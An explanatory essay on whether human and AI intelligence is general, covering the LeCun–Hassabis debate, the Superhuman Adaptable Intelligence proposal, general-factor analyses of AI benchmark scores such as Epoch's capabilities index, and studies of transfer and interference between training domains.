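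Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning the ability to do well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that, in theory, a general system's architecture can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data) as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and some can run any program.

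Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

### What "given enough time and memory" is worth

Hassabis is right that no computable skill is beyond humans in principle. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and patience could carry out any program by hand, including the chess program Stockfish. But following a program is much easier than finding one. The computer that runs Stockfish can also run any other program that fits in its memory, but Stockfish still can't play draughts. A system's generality depends on what it can learn, and running on universal hardware doesn't guarantee that it can learn much.

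No single system can learn literally everything computable. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) suggests calling a predictor universally reliable if its predictions eventually become correct on every computable pattern. Legg proved that every program fails on some computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

One of Legg's proofs shows that a system may need built-in information as well as time and memory. Suppose we want to predict every sequence that a program of up to 100 bits can generate. We could run all these programs side by side and follow one that matches the data so far. But some programs get stuck and never produce another digit, so we don't know how long to wait for them. Legg's predictor avoids this problem by having the number of programs that never get stuck built in. In general, predictors this powerful need information that they can't get by watching the sequence.

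Even a problem that could be solved with enough time and memory may require far more of them than a finite system has. A person who checked one chess position per second without sleeping would need about 16 years to search as many as Stockfish can search in one second on the fastest machines. LeCun is therefore right about human chess in any game short enough for a person to finish in a lifetime.

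Humans count as more general under the goal-based definition, because it doesn't require an agent to do everything in its head. People who wanted better chess built chess engines. Hassabis's examples work the same way, but no individual could have designed and built the 747 alone, so it is better evidence for the generality of large, organised groups than of any one brain.

General intelligence in Hassabis's sense is therefore a matter of degree, and his theoretical point does little to show how general human intelligence is. The number of unfamiliar domains people have learned is better evidence. A forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, argues that humans are far from general because they would be hopeless at predicting a complicated Turing machine picked at random. A commenter replies that nothing with limited computing power could do that, whereas humans have learned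 to specialise in hundreds or thousands of domains that evolution never prepared them for, such as chemical engineering and programming. The author still thinks that humans rank low on any scale that doesn't favour human tasks, but grants that they are extremely successful.

Another commenter suggests that the nearest thing to general intelligence may be an ability to acquire skills, which produces a specialised module for each new domain. Humans would still be limited to domains they can translate into forms of thought they already have. LeCun later co-wrote a similar proposal.

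### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should give up the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It classifies existing definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the range of tasks, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

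They then require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. Every definition they consider fails at least one of these tests.

| Definition | What it measures or requires | Main fault, according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible |
| Chollet | Acquiring skills efficiently | Not consistent |
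| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not consistent |
| OpenAI | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not possible to assess |

Limiting a definition of general intelligence to human or valuable tasks is inconsistent only if "general" means "covering everything". The word doesn't have to mean that, since a hospital can be called general even though it doesn't treat animals.

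Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition unfeasible because a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But a system needn't learn each task separately, since skills such as arithmetic are useful in many of them. The tasks don't need equal shares of energy either. If environments were weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the ten heaviest would account for 99.9 percent of the total weight. Legg and Hutter also define intelligence as a score, which doesn't require a system to do well in every environment.

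Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess by human standards, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. Many animals outdo us at particular tasks, such as echolocation. More broadly, they argue that with limited time, memory and attention, humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that we feel general because we don't notice our blind spots.

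Humans can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Suppose a task is to answer yes or no about objects with 60 yes-or-no features. A complete list of answers takes 2^60 bits, or about 144 million gigabytes, and most such lists have no pattern that would allow a shorter version. Neither a human nor a computer with less storage than that could learn a patternless list, and nobody has any reason to want one. Measuring generality by the fraction of all possible problems solved gives these lists the same weight as useful problems, as the uniform average does.

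Chess and echolocation are better evidence because they have plenty of structure and are useful to someone. Some blind people do learn to echolocate by clicking their tongues, though not as precisely as bats. These examples show that human generality has gaps even among worthwhile tasks, so humans are a poor standard for the most general intelligence possible. The gaps are still consistent with humans being more general than bats.

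### Whether an adaptable system is already general

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

A system like this would be general in the goal-achieving sense, because after some practice in an unfamiliar domain, it would achieve goals there better than a person could. It would also be far more general than humans if we judge generality by how much a system learns, as Yudkowsky and Soares advise. If the no-free-lunch theorem ruled out general intelligence, it would also rule out SAI, because to learn every important task quickly, a system needs expectations that suit all of them. The theorem doesn't rule out SAI, because important tasks are only a small part of all possible tasks,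 and the same reasoning applies to general intelligence.

LeCun moved close to this view of intelligence later in 2026. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he says real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, rather than in accumulated knowledge or skills. This standard is stricter than SAI, which allows time to practise, but both concern unfamiliar problems.

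A real difference might be that an SAI becomes narrow once it has adapted. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry, because a specialist would do each job better with the same resources. If two copies of an SAI each learn a different job, neither can do the other's work, just as a surgeon usually can't stand in for an airline pilot. But the original system could have learned either job.

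An SAI might forget what it knew about proteins while learning to do laundry. Its Legg–Hutter score wouldn't fall, because the agent starts afresh in each environment. But many real goals require several skills at once. Someone who runs a restaurant needs cooking, accounting and tact on the same evening, so an agent that could hold only one skill at a time would often fail.

SAI also has some of the faults that its inventors find in other definitions. It isn't feasible if read literally, because no system can outperform a careful human at noughts and crosses. Measuring how fast a system learns requires choosing the tasks and the level it has to reach, so an SAI test needs a growing list of tasks, just as OpenAI's definition does.

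The list also depends on which tasks count as useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave "utility" undefined. If utility means economic value, SAI covers much the same work as OpenAI's definition, plus valuable work that humans can't do. If a task is useful whenever someone wants the result, SAI comes very close to the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains.

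## Whether AI capabilities rise together

If AI abilities rise together, so that a model that gets better at mathematics usually gets better at law too, a few test scores are enough to predict roughly how a model will do in untested domains. Otherwise, even good results in ten domains are a poor guide to performance in another. Psychologists have studied whether abilities rise together in people for over a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

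The models' scores correlate even more strongly than people's do. Explaining why is harder, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything and developers choose which abilities to work on.

### Spearman and the positive manifold

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. When all the tests in a set correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together exactly, and 0 means that they show no tendency to rise or fall together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Researchers have found the pattern in many cultures, and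 in orangutans, dogs and deer.

The general factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of this shared variation. One way to extract it is principal component analysis. It first rescales each test so that its variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 1. With n tests, the total variance is then n. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

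If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the weights are all equal, and

share of the first component = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

When three tests correlate with one another at 0.5, the first component accounts for 67 percent of the variance. It would still account for 33 percent if the tests were unrelated, so the share from a small set of tests overstates how closely they are related. With twelve tests that correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, the share is 50 to 54 percent. In studies of people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside the variation peculiar to each test, so it usually gives a somewhat lower share of the total.

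### Three explanations of the human pattern

Spearman thought one ability, which he called g, contributed to all the scores. He described it as a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain.

Godfrey Thomson offered a different explanation in 1916. If the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated processes and each test draws on 500 of them at random, any two tests will share about 250 processes. That is half of what each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the human figure even though this mind has no general ability.

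A third explanation is that abilities help each other grow. A child who reads well can learn arithmetic from books, and arithmetic later helps with science. On this account, abilities that were unrelated at first become correlated over the years.

Supporters of a single ability point out that general factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts job performance and health. But Thomson's theory also predicts very similar factors, as long as each set has enough tests to cover most of the processes. A summary can also predict well without causing anything, just as a stock market index is a good guide to how most shares moved on a given day without causing them to move.

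The explanations differ on what happens when someone improves. Raising a single underlying ability would raise every score, whereas improving a few of Thomson's processes would raise scores only on the tests that use them.

### Stronger correlations in AI models

Ilić and Gignac collected scores for 3,862 language models in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. Models with more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, tended to score higher, but the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters.

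The comparison with people isn't quite fair. Nine of the 12 AI tests came from one exam battery, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. The tests were also long, with a median of 300 questions, which reduces random error and so strengthens correlations. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests, and even on verbal tests alone, people's scores correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

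These models are long out of date, but later studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounts for 75 percent of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Across 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different effort settings, the first component accounted for 79 percent of the variance.

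AI models' creative abilities also tend to rise together. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that a single factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance. This factor remained after the researchers controlled for the models' reasoning ability, so reasoning alone doesn't explain why performance in the creative domains is correlated. A strong general factor in one set of tests therefore needn't be the same as the general factor in another.

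The research organisation Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another coding benchmark. However, some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

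### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because the scores agree so well, Epoch combines them into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI compares it to a chess player's Elo rating. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability does. Leaving aside lucky guesses,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

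Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 160 should score 88 percent. Models at 170 and 180 should score 98.2 and 99.8 percent, so their scores barely differ. A harder benchmark would separate them more clearly, and the index links easy and hard benchmarks through models tested on both.

As with Elo ratings, only differences between index values are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The scale has no maximum. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A highly specialised model can get a low score even if it is excellent in its own domain.

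Epoch also calculates separate scores for some domains. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 in software. Astra therefore leads overall and Fable 5.1 leads in software, but such small gaps may change because Epoch recalculates all the scores as new results arrive. In Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 166.

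The index is built on the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model's capability, so its existence can't be evidence that capability has one dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested the assumption with a principal component analysis of the underlying scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. This share is smaller than in the other studies, but the benchmarks were more varied, ranging from graduate-level science questions to video games and computer-aided design. The share is approximate because Epoch filled in missing scores using the results of similar models.

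The second component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", was only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model has to act on its own, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to understanding video and to the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-ranked models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

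### How unrelated skills can correlate

Unlike people who take an intelligence test, each AI model is designed to beat the previous one, and this alone can produce a strong correlation between skills. In the invented example below, developers release two models a year and improve both skills every year.

| Year | Model | Mathematics | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 25 | 15 |
| 1 | B | 15 | 25 |
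| 2 | C | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | D | 45 | 55 |
| 3 | E | 85 | 75 |
| 3 | F | 75 | 85 |

Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. But across all six models, the two skills correlate at 0.92, and the first principal component accounts for 96 percent of the variance.

To correct for this, researchers estimate how fast each score rises with release date and analyse what is left. Krakauer did this with 19 models and five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all the correlations stayed positive. Zhu found a drop from 74.5 to 59.6 percent of the variance that the benchmarks share, but the estimate used only 96 configurations and was so uncertain that there may have been no drop.

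Even so, the trend over time reflects real improvement in newer models, and a rise in every score from year to year is one clear sense in which capabilities rise together. The corrected figures show more narrowly that, of two models released at the same time, the one better at math is usually better at coding too.

Model size raises a similar problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, which developers choose and we could look up. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size in that study lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlation between tests given to humans.

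Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which may give them similar strengths. And developers know which benchmarks their customers look at. If every company spends more each year on improving its scores on all the popular benchmarks, those scores will rise together even if the skills are unrelated.

Saturation, by contrast, can make the general factor appear weaker even though the abilities are as closely related as before. When nearly every model gets almost full marks on a test, the remaining differences are mostly chance, so they correlate little with scores on other tests.

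### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already begun to weaken. He divided models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using two benchmarks for mathematics, one for general knowledge and one for coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
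| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the second period, companies mostly followed the same approach of training bigger models on more data. The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks these models improved most on difficult problems where a long search helps, while other models remained better at recalling what they had learned.

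The fall to 64 percent is very weak evidence because the last period has only four models. Krakauer checked some of his results against chance by randomly shuffling the scores on each benchmark, which destroys any real relationship between them. With the seven models of the third period, about one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64 percent or more. Chance would produce such a figure more often with four models, and Krakauer accepts that the last period is too small for a statistical test. The best models in that period were also close to full marks on some older benchmarks, which would weaken the correlations anyway.

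The earlier periods are a little more informative. When Krakauer added a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, the share fell from 92 percent in the second period to 77 percent in the third, with seven models in each. He says the passage of time can't explain this drop because models within a period are nearly the same age. But the second period lasted over a year, while the third lasted only six months. Scores on one of his mathematics benchmarks were rising by about 34 points a year, so a shared upward trend could have inflated the 92 percent figure more than the 77 percent figure.

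When Krakauer adds models in order of release and keeps the old ones, the first component always explains at least 90 percent of the variance across four benchmarks. The old models are so much worse at everything that they hide any differences among the new ones.

He also finds signs of trade-offs between skills. After he removes the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. The arithmetic would produce about this average even without trade-offs. The first component is almost a plain average of the scores, so removing it leaves how far each score is above or below the model's own average. A model can't be above its own average on every benchmark, so with five benchmarks and equal weights, the remaining correlations have to average about −1/4.

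Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. These correlations may reflect narrower abilities beneath the general one, much like those psychologists find in people.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A correlation between a "reasoning" benchmark and a "coding" benchmark is evidence about reasoning and coding only if the benchmarks measure those abilities, and often nobody has checked. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which just over half presented any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had reviewed eight benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed. Epoch couldn't grade the other four because too little information about them had been published.

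In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how over 4,000 open models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They found a strong general factor, closely tied to model size. To test whether the rest of the variation followed the benchmarks' labels, they reassigned questions to benchmarks at random. Their more flexible statistical models often fitted the shuffled data well too, so the labels explain only part of how questions group together.

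Leaderboards are also least reliable at the top. Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's general ability after controlling for factors such as who submitted it and how its developers tuned it. About 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there after this adjustment, but only one of those in the top 1 percent did.

Zhu tested in two ways whether the four benchmarks of professional work and tool use measure anything that the others don't. First, Zhu checked whether these four form a factor of their own, and by a rule fixed in advance, they don't. Second, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the variation in the hidden scores, and a set of three factors explained 81 percent. This small improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, which were less accurate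 overall. A single number therefore summarizes these benchmarks well, though it probably misses something.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent and each takes separate work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

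AI capabilities have sometimes risen separately and sometimes together. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks without separate training for each one.

Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on models that act for themselves, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if one kind of training improved everything. But Epoch notes that this training might also help in other domains.

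Many cases are possible between the two worlds, and Thomson's overlapping processes would be one of them. For example, checking each step of an argument is useful in both mathematics and law, so work on one would help somewhat with the other but do little for recognising objects in a video.

The difference matters most for abilities that nobody is paying for. In the deep world, these improve anyway, while in the contingent world, models keep improving in all areas only as long as companies can afford to work on all of them at once. Epoch doubts there is any limit in principle to how many abilities developers can cover this way.

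To tell the worlds apart, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training, then checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. The trend over time also helps, because if an ability that no developer has worked on still improves from one generation of models to the next, the improvement must have come from work on something else.

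It is hard to know what counts as unusual, because companies don't publish everything their models learn from. Benchmarks also get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is. A more direct test would be to train a model in one domain and measure it in others.

The study by Haznitrama and colleagues comes fairly close to Epoch's proposal. They adapted three psychological tests for AI, including one in which a model searches for tokens hidden in boxes while avoiding boxes it has already ruled out. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep reading predicts. However, one component, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. The study tested just ten models, so the true correlation for the puzzles could be anywhere from about −0.6 to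 0.7. Such puzzles have also been used since the 1930s, so developers may well have trained models on them.

### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on another set of unfamiliar tasks taken from Epoch's office work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. They argue that benchmark scores can be misleading about such work for several reasons, including that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models specifically for a benchmark.

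In this October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent, much as their similar index scores would suggest. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index. Neither of these newer models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task.

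If one number determined performance everywhere, models that tie on the index should do about equally well on these tasks too. The gap is therefore some evidence against the deep reading. It is also in the direction we would expect from Claudiness, since office work requires a model to find information, use tools and keep going without help. But the October round had only 11 tasks, so two models could tie on eight of them and still end up 17 points apart if one did about 60 points worse on the other three.

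## When a gain in one domain costs another

AI models that are good at mathematics are usually good at coding too, but a developer can't infer from this how more mathematics training will affect a particular model's coding. To find out, researchers train a model in one domain and test it in others. They call the effect on the other domains transfer, which is positive if performance improves and negative if it gets worse. Negative transfer is also called interference.

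Experiments have found both kinds, sometimes between the same two domains. In some cases an ability that seemed lost came back after a little practice.

### Why sharing helps and hurts

A neural network turns its input into internal features, such as the edges in a picture or the subject of a sentence, and computes its output from them. Tasks that need the same feature can share it, so a network that already recognises digits on price tags needs little extra training to read bus numbers.

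Sharing features between tasks causes interference when the tasks need different responses to the same feature. For example, a model might learn from mathematics problems to write "Wait" after its first answer and check its work. This habit is useful in an exam but out of place in an email to a landlord. If the same features control both kinds of writing, training on mathematics can make the model's emails worse.

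Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues have analysed a different trade-off, which arises when a system does two tasks at once. Counting coins and listening to a telephone number are each easy alone, but doing them together is hard because both use number words. According to *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), sharing features between tasks speeds up learning and helps a network generalise, but even modest overlap can drastically limit how many tasks it can do at once without interference. Separate features would remove the conflict, but the network would then have to learn the number words twice.

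*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deeper networks with more complex tasks. Developers can influence whether a network shares features between tasks by training it on them one at a time or several at once. The better choice depends on how much is lost by doing the tasks in turn. For software the loss is often small, because an operator can run two copies of a program and give each one a task.

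### What mathematics training does to other abilities

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy worked solutions from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was correct. The table shows the average percentage score for each group of four tests.

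| Tests | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other language tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved mathematics by a similar amount, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved the average score on the other language tasks. It also lowered the coding score from 29.7 to 21.9 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6 percent. The drop in coding isn't visible in the average for other reasoning tasks because supervised fine-tuning raised the score on a planning test from 10.7 to 68.6 percent. The starting score on that test may have been so low partly because the untrained model didn't give its answers in the required form.

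Reinforcement learning probably did less damage because it changed the model less. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning chose 14 words that the original model would have ranked differently. The model trained by the other method chose 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively" picked up from its mathematics training. They also tested more than 20 existing models and found the same difference between the two methods. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

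Reinforcement learning doesn't always transfer well, though. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped models solve puzzles but often made them worse at coding, the opposite of what Huan and colleagues found. The effect of mathematics training on coding evidently depends on the model and how it is trained.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. Logic training raised its mathematics score by 24 percentage points, almost as much as the 26 points from mathematics training itself. But mathematics training raised its logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 from logic training.

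*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar pattern and attributes it to the text used in pretraining. Mathematics, code and science gain from training in other domains because they are common in that text, while logic puzzles and questions about tables are rarer and need training of their own. On this account, much of the apparent transfer is the model getting better at using what it had already learned. Consistent with this, training in other domains improved easy mathematics and coding much more than difficult contest problems.

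### Later training can undo earlier training

The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science alone, it scored 38.3 percent on a science test. Further training on mathematics lowered this to 25.4 percent. When they trained the model on mathematics first and then science, it scored 40.8 percent in science and did slightly better in mathematics than after mathematics training alone.

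Training on science also lowered the model's logic performance, whichever subject came first. But a model trained on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic problems scored 95.4 percent on logic, compared with 88.1 percent for one trained only on logic. It also did better at science than the science-only model, though it scored about 2 points lower at mathematics than the mathematics-only model. The conflict between logic and science therefore came from the training schedule rather than a lack of capacity in the model.

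In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) studied how such damage happens by training another 4-billion-parameter model on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 percent after the mathematics stage to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. Briefly retraining the model on mathematics restored the score to 66.0 percent, and no other score fell by more than 0.6 points.

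The later training hadn't erased the model's mathematical ability. Training in any one domain barely changed most of the model's parameters, and different domains mostly changed different units in the network. But the model relied heavily on the same units for mathematics and question answering, so a small change made for one could disrupt the other. The direction of the changes also mattered. Training on coding and training on mathematics mostly pushed the units they both changed in the same direction, and training on coding alone raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6 percent. Training on mathematics and training on question answering pushed units in opposite directions in some layers.

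Ding and colleagues tested this explanation by undoing part of the question-answering training, without any further training. They chose units that both domains used, that had changed a lot, and that training on the two domains had pushed in conflicting directions. Reversing the changes to 1.3 percent of units recovered a fifth of the lost mathematics performance, while doing the same to an equal number of random units recovered none. Reversing 9.8 percent recovered 57 percent of the loss and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. They ran each training sequence only once, so the small differences could be due to chance, but the fall and recovery in mathematics are much larger.

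*One Step, One Lead* (2026) cites several other teams that found that skills transfer unevenly, that new training can damage earlier skills, and that the order of training affects the results. These problems are common, but better scheduling and a little revision can repair much of the damage.

### Room for more languages

Some competition remains even with a good schedule, because a model has a limited number of parameters. Languages are convenient for measuring this, since researchers can add them one at a time and use the same test for each. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts text, and fitted this formula:

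loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of text per language. L is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are positive constants. The positive exponent, 0.11, means that adding languages raises the loss unless the model grows. The negative exponent, −0.04, means that the model needs slightly less text in each language because it also learns from the others.

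By this formula, covering four times as many languages without performing worse on any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs about 32 percent less text than before. Training compute grows with the product of model size and text, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8. Four separate models of the original size would take only slightly more compute to train (4 times the original amount), but together they would have almost three times as many parameters to store as the single large model.

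Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much training on a second language helps or hinders performance in the first. Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, as did Swedish and Norwegian, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B did not predict how much B helped A.

The penalty for adding languages was smaller in larger models, so the results on mathematics and logic, which came from models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, may not hold for the leading models, which are far larger. Languages may also be unusually easy to combine, because texts in different languages describe much the same world, while domains such as protein structure and persuasion have less in common.

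### Dividing a fixed budget

A simple model shows how positive transfer and a trade-off can coexist. Suppose a developer divides a training budget of 100 units between skills A and B, and each skill's score is

log₁₀(1 + its own share + t × the other skill's share)

The number t is the transfer between the skills. If t is 0.5, a unit of training in one skill adds the equivalent of half a unit of training in the other, and if t is −0.5, it cancels half a unit. The logarithm makes the returns from training diminish.

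| Transfer | 50 units each | 60 units for A, 40 for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t = 0.5 | A 1.88, B 1.88 | A 1.91, B 1.85 |
| t = 0 | A 1.71, B 1.71 | A 1.79, B 1.61 |
| t = −0.5 | A 1.41, B 1.41 | A 1.61, B 1.04 |

Moving ten units from B to A makes B worse in every row, even where the skills help each other, because B gains only half as much from A's training there as it would from its own. The trade-off disappears only when t reaches 1, at which point A and B are in effect one skill.

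A bigger budget can hide the trade-off. With no transfer, doubling the budget to 200 and splitting it evenly raises both scores from 1.71 to 2.00. For example, two systems might have a budget of 100 and two a budget of 200, with one system in each pair spending 60 percent on A and the other spending 60 percent on B. Across all four, the two scores have a correlation of 0.49, even though each system gave up some of one skill to get more of the other.

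In 1986, the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong described how differences in resources can hide a trade-off. An animal that finds much more food than others can both lay more eggs and live longer, even though the food it uses to produce eggs can't also keep it alive. Because of this trade-off, biologists had expected animals that laid more eggs to die younger. Similarly, people with expensive houses often have expensive cars because they have more money, although money spent on a house can't buy a car.

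The sign of the correlation depends on whether animals differ more in how much they have or in how they divide it. If the two vary independently, the covariance between the amounts spent on the two purposes, which has the same sign as their correlation, is

m(1 − m)σ² − v(μ² + σ²)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the budget, and m and v are the mean and variance of the share that goes to the first purpose. For the four systems above, the expression equals 625 − 250 = 375. If they had split their budgets 80/20 and 20/80, it would equal 625 − 2,250 = −1,625, and the correlation between their scores would be −0.60.

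Later evidence from biology fits the model. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites a review of many studies, which often found little or no sign of the expected trade-offs in living animals. It also cites another review, which found that genes for longer survival tend to go with better results on other traits.

AI models differ enormously in their training budgets, so the strong correlations between their benchmark scores are no evidence against trade-offs inside a single model. Finding such trade-offs requires holding the budget fixed.

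### Specialists and generalists at equal cost

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a specialist beats a generalist with the same resources. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which was accurate because it was designed and trained for that one problem.

In the budget model, a specialist beats a generalist with the same budget in its own domain whenever transfer, t, is below 1. A specialist that spends all 100 units on A scores 2.00, while a generalist that splits them evenly scores at most 1.88 in the table. But someone who needs both skills needs two specialists, with a total budget of 200. A generalist matches both of them with a budget of 200/(1 + t), which is 133 if t is 0.5, 200 if t is 0 and 400 if t is −0.5. For the same total budget, the generalist therefore does better than the two specialists if t is positive.

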